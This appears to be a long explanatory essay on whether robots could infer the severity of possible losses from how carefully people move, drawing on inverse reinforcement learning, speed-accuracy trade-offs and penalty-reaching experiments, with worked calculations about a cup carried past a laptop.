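# Reading the magnitude of stakes from how carefully humans move

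## Choices, movements and the size of a possible loss

Robots can learn a task by watching a person perform it. Many methods rely on the person's choices, such as which object she picks up or which route she takes. These choices show which outcomes she prefers, but often not how bad the worst outcome would be. Her movements may provide some of that information, since people often slow down, keep further away or pause when a mistake would be serious.

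Suppose someone carrying a full cup of coffee across a desk goes around the left side of an open laptop. The next day, she goes around the left side of a cushion in the same spot. Spilled coffee would ruin the laptop, while the cushion would only need a wash. A list of her routes would have the same entry for both days, but a recording of her hand might show that she moved the cup more slowly past the laptop, swung it a few centimeters wider, or stopped for a moment first.

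A *demonstration* is a recorded performance of a task from which a machine is to learn, such as each of the two trips with the cup. Its *kinematics* are the measurable position, speed, acceleration and timing of the movement. The *stakes* are what the person can gain or lose depending on how the action turns out. *Severity* is how bad one particular outcome, such as coffee in the keyboard, is for that person, expressed as an amount rather than only a rank.

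*Care* means anything a person does, at some disadvantage to herself, to make failure less likely, such as slowing down or using both hands. The word describes behavior, so a nervous person who moves as usual has taken no care in this sense. The *margin* is the distance she keeps between the movement and the place where it would fail. A *hesitation* is a pause, delay or reversal before or during a movement. It may be a form of care, or she may have forgotten where she was taking the cup.

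Roboticists have used nearly the same scene. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a person teaches a robot how far to stay from a laptop by starting the arm over the middle of the laptop and moving it out to the distance she wants. In *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025) had the system work out the distance. They filmed seven short videos of one participant safely moving objects around other objects on a table, then combined the distances the participant kept with a language model's ratings of which pairs of objects are dangerous together. When the system had to find a shelf for a cup, it rated the shelf with a laptop riskiest and the one with a keyboard next. Its picks for the most and least risky option matched those of 17 people who watched the same clips. But Chen and colleagues say the risk values have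 no absolute meaning, so they rank the laptop above the keyboard without measuring how much worse a wet laptop would be.

### Why the order of outcomes is not enough

A machine that acts in the world has to weigh small chances of harm against ordinary gains, so it needs to know how large the harm would be. Suppose a robot could save two seconds by swinging the cup straight over the laptop, at an added one-in-a-thousand chance of a spill. If a spill would take the owner a minute to wipe up, the shortcut loses her an average of 0.06 seconds and is worth taking. It is not worth taking if a spill would lose her forty hours of work, because the average loss is then 144 seconds. Knowing that she prefers a dry laptop to a wet one does not help the robot decide. Even if it saw her refuse the shortcut, and she judged the odds correctly, it would learn only that a spill would lose her more than about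 half an hour.

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A person might take the same care over a likely small loss as over an unlikely large one, so an observer who wants to infer the severity from her care also needs some idea of how probable she thought the loss was.

The same gap appears in the training of language models, where people mark the better of two answers. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that correcting a dangerous medical error and fixing some spelling each count as one win in the data. They prove that no training method using only such comparisons can always find the model its developer would like best. Repeating each comparison does not obviously help, because nearly everyone would choose the improved answer in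 both cases, and the two improvements would look equally important judging by how often people chose them. Most preference datasets also hold only one comparison for each pair of answers.

One proposed remedy is to ask people how much they would pay to get the better of two answers. Five labelers gave such amounts for more than 25,000 pairs of answers. A model trained on these amounts predicted further amounts with a mean squared error about 56% smaller than that of a model trained on plain choices. I think this is decent evidence that plain choices leave out how strongly people prefer one answer, which they can report.

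A person who shows a robot how to carry a cup doesn't say how much could be lost, so the robot would have to infer this from what she does.

### Inferring rewards from behavior

A machine can learn from a demonstration in two ways. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates them with a robot that learns to drive across a city. The robot can copy the expert's actions, such as turning right at a certain junction, but this gives it no guidance at a junction the expert never visited. Or it can try to infer what the expert was after, perhaps roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and plan its own route accordingly. The second approach is called *inverse reinforcement learning* because it infers the rewards that would explain observed behavior. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave it its standard form in 2000. According to the survey *Dynamic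 Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted both a model of how humans and animals learn and a way to give an artificial agent a reward to act on.

A well-known weakness of the method is that many different reward functions fit the same behavior. A penalty of ten for a wet laptop and a penalty of ten thousand may both lead to the left-hand route. Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, argue that this makes it hard to tell a catastrophe, such as a robot injuring someone, from an outcome that is merely undesirable. They propose using signs of carefulness to tell the two apart, such as an operator slowing a robot down when a person is nearby.

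### Why slowing down can count as care

Slowness can reveal something about stakes because it usually makes a person more accurate. The *speed-accuracy trade-off* is the tendency of faster movements to be less accurate, and *EEG correlates of Fitts's law during preparation for action* gives the everyday example of putting a key into a lock. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, traces the first demonstrations for movements to 1899. In 1911, an experimenter found a similar effect in choices by asking people which of two lines was longer; their accuracy varied with the time they took. Researchers have since found the trade-off in monkeys, bumblebees and house-hunting ants. It gives the woman with the cup a reason to slow down beside the laptop, since taking a little more time steadies her hand.

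### Three questions about movement and stakes

It is easy to run together three questions that need different evidence:

- Does movement change when the stakes change?
- Does it change by degrees, with more care for a larger possible loss?
- Can an observer who sees only the movement work back to the stakes?

Experimenters can test whether stakes affect movement by changing the consequences of a mistake and keeping the rest of the task the same. *The influence of object identity on obstacle avoidance reaching behaviour* (2014) comes close to the cup example. Participants reached for a target as quickly as they could, past a glass that was either full of water or empty. The two glasses had the same shape, so only the consequences of a collision differed. When a collision was likely, people's hands veered further from the full glass than from the empty one.

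Kangur, Billino and Hesse (2017), in *Keeping Safe*, ran a similar test with 28 people, a fragile martini glass and a sturdier lager glass. The hand took much the same path past both, but the movement lasted about 15 milliseconds longer with the martini glass on the table. The comparison is less clean because a martini glass narrows towards the stem and leaves the hand more room, which could have hidden a difference in margin. The delay is also shorter than the 33 milliseconds between frames in a 30-frame-per-second video, so it would not show up in a recording of a single reach. Kangur and colleagues could detect it because they used a motion tracker and averaged over many reaches.

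People can also take more care without slowing down. Schmitt, Jendro and colleagues (2026), in *Motivational consequences influence obstacle crossing strategies*, told one group of young adults that touching an obstacle would cost them money and make them repeat trials. This group generally lifted their feet higher over the obstacles and touched them less often than a group that heard no such threat. They walked no more slowly, however, so a machine that measured only speed would have missed the threat's effect.

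None of these experiments can show whether care increases gradually with the stakes, because each compares only two levels. People might instead have an ordinary way of moving and a careful one, and switch between them once a loss seems serious enough. In that case, a machine could detect that the stakes had passed some threshold but might not be able to distinguish a ruined laptop from a house fire. Testing this would require at least three levels of stakes, preferably in a common unit such as points or money.

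Inferring the stakes from a movement is harder still. An experimenter who swaps the glass knows why the reach slowed down, but an observer who sees one slow reach can't tell whether the cause is the stakes, fatigue, lack of skill or an unfamiliar object. Heitz makes a related point that an average response time reflects both the person's strategy and the difficulty of the task. In *From Movement Kinematics to Object Properties*, Lastrico, Carfi and colleagues (2021) had a humanoid robot judge from camera images whether a person was moving an object carefully. Its accuracy reached 81.3%, though it did poorly on short movements without obstacles. The result is useful, but an observer can't infer the size of a possible loss from a yes-or-no judgment of carefulness.

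These kinds of research therefore address different questions. Experiments on walking mostly test whether movement changes with the stakes. Reaching tasks that deduct points for errors, along with studies of reward size and decision time, can show whether the size of the change depends on the size of the stakes. Cost models fitted to recorded movement, and tests of robots and people as observers, address how to infer the stakes from movement. Observations of drivers and surgeons involve real losses, but many other things usually change along with the stakes.

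### What lies beyond choices

How fast to carry the cup is itself a choice, even if the person hardly thinks about it, so "beyond choices" here means beyond the choices that a record normally includes, such as left or right, or this answer or that one. Unlike those choices, the amount of care is graded, and more of it requires giving something up. The *price of care* is the time, effort or reward that the person gives up for one more unit of care. Someone who takes an extra second to carry the cup past the laptop gives up that second for a smaller chance of a spill. This resembles the amounts that Whitfill and Slocum collected, except that their labelers only stated what they would pay, whereas she actually gives up the second. How much that second is worth to her depends on whether she is in a hurry, which the observer may not know.

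In Hanslope and Aitchison's computer game, players took more care by holding down a key for longer, and lost points for doing so. The program could therefore record both how much care a player took and how many points it lost them. Hanslope and Aitchison left it to future work to infer care from actual human behavior, with speed as one possible sign. That inference would face all the difficulties of interpreting real movement.

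Many records lack the detail needed to infer stakes from how carefully people move. A list of routes doesn't include speeds, and a coarse one doesn't show how wide a margin people kept from hazards either. Even when a robot demonstration includes the timing, engineers often have good reason to change it. *DemoSpeedup* (2025) assumes that slow human demonstrations are the main reason robots trained on them are slow, and it speeds up each part of a recording according to how much precision that part seems to need. But a task can need great precision when little is at stake, as in threading a needle, where a miss does almost no harm.

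*Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026) speeds up remote-controlled demonstrations to match the pace of demonstrations given with a handheld device. The arm speeds up most near grasps and releases, by a median factor of 1.57 compared with 1.28 in transit, because people using the remote controls slow down more at those points. The controls probably caused much of the hesitation that the conversion removes. If the demonstrator also slowed down because the object was fragile, the conversion may remove some of that slowing too.

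## What choices leave open and what paying for care can reveal

Even a perfect record of every route the woman had ever taken with her cup would not let a robot work out how bad a wet laptop would be for her. The amount of care she takes can narrow this down, but only if the robot also knows how burdensome each unit of care is for her and how much safer it makes the trip.

### Different rewards, same behavior

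A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that a demonstrator follows the policy with the highest average total reward, or something close to it. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy that is. If the woman loses 1 point for each second of delay and 2,500 for a spill, she will act just as she would if she lost 10 and 25,000.

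This is mostly harmless, like measuring a desk in inches instead of centimeters. To decide whether to take a shortcut, the robot only needs to know how many seconds of delay are as bad as one spill. But behavior often doesn't determine this ratio either.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much a demonstrator's behavior leaves undetermined about her reward function under several common assumptions about how she acts. If she always acts optimally, some pairs of reward functions lead to the same best actions but rank the remaining policies differently. The only exception is a world with one situation and two actions. A robot that had learned the wrong function of the pair would do fine as long as it could take the best route, but if that route were blocked, it might choose badly among the others.

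Another approach is to keep every reward function that fits the demonstrations, as Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) do in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. They require the rewards to add up to one, so the scale comes from a convention, not the data. Each new demonstrator, even an imperfect one, can only shrink the set. But the set can still contain a constant reward function, under which a spill is no worse than a dry laptop. No demonstration can rule that function out, because every policy is equally good under it. Kim and colleagues therefore need extra rules for choosing within the set.

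### Why refusing a risk gives only a lower bound

When the woman in the earlier example refuses a shortcut that would save two seconds but carry a one-in-a-thousand chance of a spill, she shows only that a spill would be worse for her than losing 2,000 seconds. Refusing the same shortcut every day for a year would not show how much worse.

A different shortcut could narrow the range. If she accepts one that saves two seconds at a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a spill, the loss must be below 20,000 seconds, so it is between about half an hour and five and a half hours. Earlier theoretical work, which Skalse and Abate review, also found that combining several environments leaves fewer possible rewards. Narrowing the range gets harder as the loss grows. Someone who would lose a million seconds, or about 280 hours, would take the two-second shortcut only if the chance of a spill were below two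 in a million. Nobody can judge such odds by eye, and an experimenter would struggle to arrange them.

Choices reveal even less when nothing can go wrong by accident. If a person who never slips walks around a hole, her choice shows only that falling in would be worse for her than the detour. It doesn't show how much worse, because she would take the same detour around a muddy puddle or a mineshaft.

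### Inconsistent choices

People don't always choose the same way, and their inconsistency gives some information about how much better one option is than another. In a common model called *Boltzmann rationality*, a person usually picks the better option but picks the worse one more often when the difference in value is small. With two routes, the logarithm of the odds of taking the better one equals the difference in value multiplied by β, which measures how consistent the person is.

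Suppose the woman refuses the original shortcut on 95% of her trips. The odds are 19 to 1, and their natural logarithm is about 2.9. If β is 1 per second, the safe route is better by an average of 2.9 seconds, and a spill is as bad as losing about 4,900 seconds. If β is 0.1, the safe route is better by 29 seconds, and a spill is as bad as losing about 31,400. The same choices give estimates that differ more than sixfold, depending on how consistent the observer assumes she is.

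The observer could try to measure β separately, perhaps from how often she takes the longer of two harmless routes. Even then, once the possible loss is serious, her choices soon stop showing how large it is. With β at 1, someone who would lose 20,000 seconds takes the shortcut about once in 66 million trips. Someone who would lose 200,000 takes it even less often, but no real record is long enough to show the difference.

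Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer knows β and sees the full pattern of choices, any remaining uncertainty about the reward function doesn't affect how it ranks policies. But that uncertainty matters for judging severity, because choices can't distinguish between reward functions that divide reward differently among an action's possible outcomes while keeping the same average. The woman may avoid the laptop because of a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 20,000 seconds, or she may dislike reaching over it by an amount worth 20 seconds, whether or not anything spills. Both explanations predict the same choices from her, but they have different implications for a robot with a steadier arm. A lower chance of spilling would make the shortcut attractive only under the first explanation. The proof covers only a robot that acts in the environment where the observer learned the reward.

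### Small errors about the person

An observer also has to make assumptions about how the person sees the task, such as how likely she thinks a spill is. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study what happens when such assumptions are slightly wrong. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they rank all policies the same way. An arbitrarily small error in the assumed probabilities, or in how much the person discounts the future, can produce a distance of around 0.5, at which two reward functions have almost nothing in common.

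These results are worst cases. Skalse and Abate note that an observer who can rule out many reward functions in advance may avoid some of them, provided the true one isn't ruled out. They also find that assuming the wrong β does no harm under their measure of distance, which ignores overall scale. If the observer infers all the rewards together, including the value of a second, the wrong β changes them all by the same factor and leaves their ranking intact. But if the observer fixes the value of a second beforehand, the wrong β leads to a wrong estimate of the size of the loss, as in the example above.

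### What the price of care adds

Because care comes in degrees, the woman has reason to add more until a little more is no longer worth the effort. Where she stops depends on how much she could lose, so her level of care is evidence of the stakes.

Let c be the amount of care and k the price of one unit. Without any care, the action fails with probability q. Suppose each unit of care halves that probability, and a failure costs her L. Her average total cost is then

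kc + q·2^(−c)·L

The cost of care rises steadily with c, while the expected loss halves with each unit. The total is lowest where a tiny bit of extra care costs exactly as much as it saves. Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives k = q·ln 2·2^(−c)·L, so

L = k·2^c / (q·ln 2)

where ln 2 is about 0.693. Take k = 1 and q = 1/4, which would be the right value if a slip sent her in one of four directions at random and one of them led over an edge. If she takes 4 units of care, the implied loss is about 92. If she takes 8 units, it is about 1,477. Each further unit doubles the inferred loss.

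The observer can infer the loss without seeing a failure. At 8 units of care, she would fail only about once in a thousand attempts, yet the implied loss is as definite as it was at 4 units. Refusing a shortcut would have shown only that both losses were above some bound.

If care comes in whole units, the amount someone chooses only narrows their potential loss to a range. Someone who prefers 4 units to both 3 and 5 must stand to lose between 64 and 128. That is still much narrower than a range with no upper limit.

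The doubling also makes the estimate sensitive to errors in measuring care. An observer who misjudges care by one unit gets the loss wrong by a factor of two, and one who misjudges it by three units is off by a factor of eight. Such an estimate may be accurate enough to tell a catastrophe from a nuisance, but not to set an insurance premium.

When a person takes no care or the maximum useful care, the observer can only put a bound on the loss. With these values of k and q, a person who stands to lose less than about 5.8 has no reason to take any care, so seeing none shows only that the loss is no more than about 5.8. There is also a limit to how slowly anyone can usefully carry a cup. If that limit corresponds to 8 units of care, she will take 8 units for every loss above about 1,477, and the observer learns only that the loss is at least about that large.

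### How the failure curve changes the answer

The *failure curve* gives the probability of failure for each amount of care. The calculation above uses a curve in which each unit of care halves this probability, but real movements may not follow it. Suppose instead that the probability is inversely proportional to the square of care, so that doubling care makes failure a quarter as likely. The same steps give L = k·c³/(2q). The table compares the implied losses, with k = 1 and q = 1/4 as before.

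| Units of care | Implied loss if each unit halves failure | Implied loss if failure falls with the square of care |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92 | 128 |
| 5 | 185 | 250 |
| 8 | 1,477 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 5,909 | 2,000 |
| 14 | 94,548 | 5,488 |

Going from 5 to 10 units of care implies a 32-fold larger loss under the halving curve and an 8-fold larger loss under the square curve. At 14 units, the two estimates of the loss differ by a factor of 17. The choice of curve matters most at high levels of care, where the losses are largest and failures are too rare to check the curve by counting them.

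Both curves give the same chance of failure at 4 units but imply different losses, because the person stops adding care when the next unit no longer helps enough. The estimate therefore depends on how steeply the curve falls at that point, so an experimenter would need to measure how often people fail at several levels of care. She could do this with a cup of water and no laptop, but the relevant curve is the one the woman believes in. Someone who wrongly thinks slowing down barely helps might rush past a laptop she values highly.

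### The value of a second

The equation gives only L/k, the loss measured in units of care. If each unit of care is ten times as burdensome for someone, perhaps because she is late, she will take 4 units of care for a loss of 923, when she would otherwise take that much for a loss of 92. An observer who doesn't know she is late would underestimate the loss tenfold. If the observer also doesn't know q, how likely she thought a slip was, even L/k can't be determined, because halving q doubles the inferred loss.

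Comparing two trips by the same person avoids some of this. If the woman takes three more units of care past the laptop than past the cushion, under the halving curve a spill on the laptop is eight times as bad. This holds whatever a second is worth to her, as long as it is worth the same on both trips and she thinks a spill is equally likely for the same level of care. A robot could learn the relative severity of several accidents this way, and would then need the absolute severity of only one.

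### Risk attitude

So far the person has cared only about average cost. *Risk sensitivity* means responding to a cost's variability as well as its average, and it can make a small loss look like a large one.

A simple way to include it is to add a penalty of θ/2 times the variance of the loss, where θ measures how much she dislikes variability. If failure has a small probability p, the average loss is pL and the variance is p(1 − p)L², which is very close to pL². Her total cost is then approximately

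kc + p·(L + (θ/2)·L²)

So she takes as much care as a risk-neutral person, who looks only at averages, would take if the loss were L + (θ/2)·L². At θ = 0.02, she takes as much care over a loss of 62 as a risk-neutral person takes over a loss of 100.

The distortion grows with the loss. Under the halving curve, 8 units of care imply a loss of 1,477 for a risk-neutral person but only about 338 for someone with θ at 0.02. If that second person stood to lose 1,000, she would move as carefully as a risk-neutral person who stood to lose 11,000. The observer is therefore most likely to confuse risk aversion with severity when the stakes are high, which is when the distinction matters most.

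Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, try to separate the two. In their model, a reward function describes the task, and a utility function describes how the demonstrator values different total rewards. They assume that the observer already knows the rewards and wants to learn only the utility. Even so, several utility functions can fit the same demonstrations but lead to different actions when the odds change. An observer who saw the best policy for every possible environment could identify the utility function, but no observer will ever have that much data. They leave open the harder problem of learning rewards and utility together, which an observer faces when she knows neither L nor θ.

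They also asked 15 members of their lab how they would act in a five-step decision problem with money as the reward. Ten of them gave answers that depended on how much money they had already collected, even in the same situation. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would have no reason to do this. Care might vary in the same way, so a person who has had a good day could move less carefully past the same laptop. Laboratory tasks with known losses can measure risk sensitivity directly, though people may not have the same attitude to losing points as to breaking a laptop.

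### Learning how variable a reward is

Most inverse reinforcement learning assigns each outcome a single reward. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) infer a distribution of rewards for each outcome, so an outcome can be good on average but unreliable. They look for rewards under which the demonstrator's total reward is at least as likely as the learner's to exceed any given amount, whereas the usual methods compare only the average totals.

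In one test, an agent in a 5-by-5 grid could go to either of two rewarding corners. The reward at one corner varied from visit to visit, with a mean and a variance of 1. The risk-averse agent chose the more reliable corner in 9 of 10 runs. From these runs, Wu and colleagues recovered both rewarding corners and the variability of the unreliable one. A standard Bayesian method missed the variability.

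Another test, closer to the question of careful movement, used a simulated running robot that had a one-in-ten chance of losing 70 points whenever it exceeded a certain speed. The penalty was meant to imitate rare but catastrophic failures. The demonstrators were programs trained to avoid bad outcomes. From ten demonstrations, the method learned to run nearly as well as they did, averaging 3,469 points to their 3,540. Its estimates of average return correlated with the true values at 0.92.

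This is a real advance in what demonstrations can reveal, but it doesn't separate severity from risk attitude. Wu and colleagues chose the risk attitude in advance, and in their main experiments the learner used only the worst 5% of outcomes. In the grid, a risk-neutral agent who found the unreliable corner slightly less rewarding would also have gone to the other corner. The method attributes the avoidance to variability because Wu and colleagues assumed that the agent dislikes variability. They report that the results hold up if the assumed attitude isn't too far from the true one, and they leave learning the attitude from demonstrations to future work. They don't claim that their method finds the one true reward.

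### A test with a cliff

Hanslope and Aitchison tested directly whether care can reveal severity. Their simulated world is a grid of 4 by 6 cells, with a cliff along one edge and a goal at the end of the cliff. Falling off ends the run with a very large penalty, and reaching the goal ends it with a medium reward. For each move, an agent chooses a direction and one of 14 levels of care. At care level c, it moves as intended with probability 1 − 2^(−c), and otherwise it goes in a random direction. Each move also reduces the agent's reward by an amount that rises linearly with c. As in the earlier halving curve, each extra level of care halves the chance of a random move, but here the agent chooses how careful to be at every step.

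They first computed the best policy, which took more care near the cliff and often moved away from it. Then they ran this policy 100 times from random starting cells and inferred the rewards with a *linear program*, a method for finding the numbers that maximize a sum while satisfying a list of inequalities. Here, the inequalities require the agent's action in each cell to be at least as good as every alternative. The alternatives include the same move with a little more or less care, and these comparisons provide the information about the size of the penalty. The program selects the rewards that satisfy the inequalities and make the chosen actions beat the next-best ones by the largest total amount.

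Hanslope and Aitchison also split each reward into a part for the cell and a part for the action. With 24 cells and 56 combinations of direction and care, this leaves 80 numbers to find instead of 1,344. They held the action part fixed, and it sets the unit for the penalty, as k does in the equation for a single action.

The program recovered a severe penalty for the cliff. A comparison method that had no information about care learned from 10,000 runs. It found the cliff and the goal but greatly underestimated the penalty. The researchers suggest that it would need far more data, which fits the earlier calculation about shortcuts. An agent that almost never steps off the cliff behaves much the same whether the penalty is large or enormous.

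In the last experiment, one of the authors played the game for 10 runs. The player started each run with 200 points, and a bar on the screen showed the current level of care and how many points each level required. The linear program no longer worked because it assumes optimal play, and nobody plays perfectly. Hanslope and Aitchison instead looked for rewards that gave the player's usual action in each cell the highest value, with a steep penalty for each cell where another action had a higher value. The inferred rewards varied considerably, probably because there were only 10 runs, but they still indicated that the cliff was severe.

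### How much the test shows

The comparison with the other method is not entirely fair. In the other method's version of the grid, every move went as intended, so an agent could fall off the cliff only by choosing to step off it. The two methods also infer rewards differently. A cleaner comparison would have kept the slippery grid and the linear program and removed only the levels of care. Hanslope and Aitchison describe a grid like this but don't report results for it.

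Another problem is that the linear program excludes rewards above 1,000. The simpler case of one action, with k = 1 and q = 1/4, shows when this limit matters. If the agent takes 4 units of care, the program estimates a loss of about 85, at which 3 and 5 units are equally bad alternatives, and the limit has no effect. But if the agent already takes the highest level of care, there is no more careful alternative to keep the estimate down. Increasing the loss always makes the agent's action look better compared with less care, so the program raises the loss until it reaches the limit.

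The same could happen if there were no levels of care at all. The linear program might then return a severe penalty simply because its constraints allowed one. Hanslope and Aitchison turned off the program's setting that favors smaller rewards. Their appendix derives the inequalities without discussing the limit, and they report no run with a different one. Such a run would show whether the recovered penalty came from the agent's care or changed with the limit.

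The human player also knew the game well, could see the price of each level of care, and had helped design the method under test. The experiment shows that a well-informed player who buys care at listed prices can leave enough evidence to reveal a severe penalty. The woman with the cup has no price list, and the observer would have to infer from her movements how much care she was taking.

### From a dial to real speed

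It is hard to decide how much slowing counts as a unit of care. One approach is to predict the usual pace for a path and treat any further slowing as care. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* offers some evidence that the usual pace can be predicted. After each recording's average speed was removed, the paper's model of demonstrators' pace explained 94% of the remaining variation in one dataset and 92% in another. That leaves little variation for the stakes to explain, though the stakes may not have varied much in those tasks. The usual pace also depends on the controls, so each device would need its own estimate.

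Margins raise a similar problem. To calculate risk fully from the distances in their videos, Chen and colleagues would also have needed to know how often objects come that close across all movements, safe and unsafe. No one had recorded unsafe movements, so they assumed that this frequency is the same for every kind of object and left it out. They prove that, under some assumptions, leaving it out doesn't change the ranking of risks. To turn the ranking into amounts, they would need to know what people give up for each extra centimeter of distance and how the chance of failure changes with distance. Videos of only safe movements don't show either.

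*Leveraging Demonstrator-perceived Precision for Safe Interactive Imitation Learning of Clearance-limited Tasks* (Oh and Matsubara, 2024) comes closest to a version of the cliff experiment with real speed. It presents a method for deciding when a robot arm should hand control back to a person during training. The system learns how fast people usually move the arm at each position and treats slow positions as needing precision. It multiplies this precision estimate by the robot's uncertainty about what to do, and hands control back when the result is high.

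Four people with robotics experience trained the arm to reach a shaft between obstacles and to thread a ring onto a peg with 2 millimeters to spare. With the better version of the system, every attempt during training succeeded, compared with about 40% for a method based only on the robot's uncertainty. After training, the robot succeeded on its own in every test run on both tasks. With the other method, it succeeded in 42.5% of runs on the shaft task and 55% on the ring task.

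So speed can carry useful information about danger in a real task, even with few demonstrators. But Oh and Matsubara used it to infer where a collision is likely. They didn't vary how bad a collision would be, so speed differed between places mostly because some gaps were narrower. To measure severity, an experimenter would have to keep the gap the same and change what the person could lose. The system also asked for help in a preset share of situations, so it only needed to know which places were riskier than others.

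The experimenters also partly controlled how much pressure people felt to hurry. A bell rang after each third of the time limit, which probably discouraged people from slowing down as much as they otherwise would have. Oh and Matsubara warn that some demonstrators may put speed ahead of safety and move fast even through a narrow gap. An observer couldn't tell from speed alone whether such a person didn't mind a collision or was just in a hurry.

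## Laboratory reaching tasks in which errors cost points

The people who trained Oh and Matsubara's robot slowed down in narrow gaps, but nobody varied how bad a collision would be. Psychologists have run simpler experiments that vary the penalty for an error. A person reaches quickly for a target on a screen and loses a known number of points if she lands in the wrong place. The experimenter sets the penalty and measures how much her reaches scatter, so he can calculate the best place to aim and compare it with where she aims.

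### Why slowing down buys accuracy

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Fitts measured how long people take to move between targets of different widths and distances. The usual form of *Fitts's law* is

T = a + b·log₂(2D/W)

where T is the movement time, D is the distance to the target, W is its width, and a and b are constants that depend on the person and the task. Because of the logarithm, halving the width always adds the same amount of time, b. If b is a tenth of a second, a 10-millimeter target takes a tenth of a second longer to hit than a 20-millimeter one, and a 5-millimeter target takes another tenth.

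The likely cause is that muscles don't carry out commands exactly, and stronger commands produce larger random errors. Wolpert Lab's *Motor planning* describes this *signal-dependent noise* as noise in neural control signals whose variance increases with the size of the signal. Fast movements need strong commands to start and stop the arm, so they end less accurately. In *Signal-dependent noise determines motor planning* (1998), Christopher Harris and Daniel Wolpert proposed that people plan movements so that the endpoint varies as little as possible. Their proposal accurately predicted the paths of eye and arm movements, as well as the trade-off in Fitts's law.

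Slowing down makes endpoints less variable, but the extra time offsets part of the benefit of using less force. Suppose someone pushes a weight across a frictionless table and brings it to rest. If she takes twice as long, she needs a quarter of the force, and each random error in the force is a quarter as large. But each error has twice as long to carry the weight off course, so it shifts the endpoint half as far as before. There are also twice as many moments at which an error can occur. Because independent errors partly cancel, the endpoints scatter about 71% as widely as before.

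Actual reaches improve faster than this, probably because people also correct the hand's path along the way. Gori (2018) models the second phase of a reach, in which the hand homes in on the target, and finds that the variance falls exponentially with time. Adding the first phase to the model reproduces Fitts's law.

If each fixed increase in movement time halves the scatter of a person's reaches, slowing down reduces misses so effectively that it is hard to infer the stakes from how much someone slows down. Suppose a person's reaches have a spread, or standard deviation, of 5 millimeters around the middle of a 10-millimeter target. She misses about 32% of the time. Halving the spread reduces this to 4.6%, and halving it again reduces it to about 6 misses in 100,000. Let k be the value to her of the time one halving takes. If she stops slowing down after one halving, the implied loss from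 a miss is about 6.7k. If she stops after two, it is about 1,350k. In Fitts's law, one halving takes time b, so if b is a tenth of a second, a 200-fold difference in losses would change her movement time by only a tenth of a second, or three frames of ordinary video.

This calculation relies on the far tails of a bell curve. Real spills also come from sneezes and loose lids, which slowing down does little to prevent. *Perceived Cost and Intrinsic Motor Variability Modulate the Speed-Accuracy Trade-Off* (2015) proposes a simpler relationship, in which movement time exceeds a personal minimum by an amount proportional to the expected penalty for an error. If that is right, doubling the penalty at a given probability of missing would double the extra time, and speed would be a much better guide to how bad an error would be.

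People seem to trade time for accuracy sensibly when they know how many points a delay will lose them. Dean, Wu and Maloney (2007) first measured how accurate each of 16 people was under four time limits. Then they offered a target whose value fell steadily to zero during the movement, at one of two rates, so each extra moment of care lost a known number of points. Thirteen of the 16 people did as well as if they had chosen the best possible movement time, within the precision of the experiment. But the most anyone could lose by missing was the value of the target, so the experiment didn't test how people respond to a severe penalty.

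Zhang, Wu and Maloney (2010), in *Planning multiple movements within a fixed time limit*, found that people were less accurate when the experimenter imposed the timing of their movements than when they chose the same timing themselves. The imposed limits reduced their expected earnings by about 17%. An observer who measured error rates under a deadline would therefore underestimate the accuracy of someone moving at her own pace.

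### Aiming away from a penalty

Julia Trommershäuser, Laurence Maloney and Michael Landy ran the best-known penalty experiments in 2003. Participants reached quickly toward a green circle that partly overlapped a red one. A hit on green earned 100 points, and a hit on red lost 0, 100 or 500 points, depending on the round. Landing in the overlap counted as hitting both circles. Participants knew these values in advance.

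When the penalty is large, aiming at the center of the green circle sends too many reaches into the red, but aiming too far from the red misses the green circle. The researchers measured each person's scatter and calculated the average score for every possible aim. People shifted their aim by millimeters, and shifted it further when the penalty was larger. Wolpert and Landy (2012) report in *Motor control is decision-making* that, within measurement error, people chose the aim that earned the most points.

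A later experiment did the same with time. Movements within one range of durations earned a reward, and movements within another range lost points. People's average durations again maximized their expected score.

Because the penalty had three levels in the same unit, these results are good evidence that care can increase by degrees. But inferring the size of the loss from where people aimed takes much more precision.

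Suppose the target runs from 0 to 20 millimeters along a line and pays 100 points. Landing below 0 loses L points, and landing above 20 earns nothing. The reaches have a spread of 5 millimeters around the aim, a. Moving the aim slightly upward gains 100 + L points for each reach that would otherwise have landed just below 0. It gives up 100 points for each reach that now lands just above 20. At the best aim, these effects balance:

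(100 + L)·e^(−a²/50) = 100·e^(−(20 − a)²/50)

Taking logarithms gives

a = 10 + 1.25·ln(1 + L/100)

in millimeters. The table shows the result for several losses.

| Points lost below 0 | Best aim | Chance of landing below 0 | Chance of landing above 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 mm | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 100 | 10.9 mm | 1.5% | 3.4% |
| 500 | 12.2 mm | 0.7% | 6.0% |
| 1,000 | 13.0 mm | 0.5% | 8.1% |
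| 10,000 | 15.8 mm | 0.08% | 20% |
| 100,000 | 18.6 mm | 0.01% | 39% |

To be careful, she leaves a margin, which makes her land above 20 more often and miss the reward. The margin grows with the logarithm of the loss, so once the loss is large, making it ten times larger moves the best aim by only about 2.9 millimeters.

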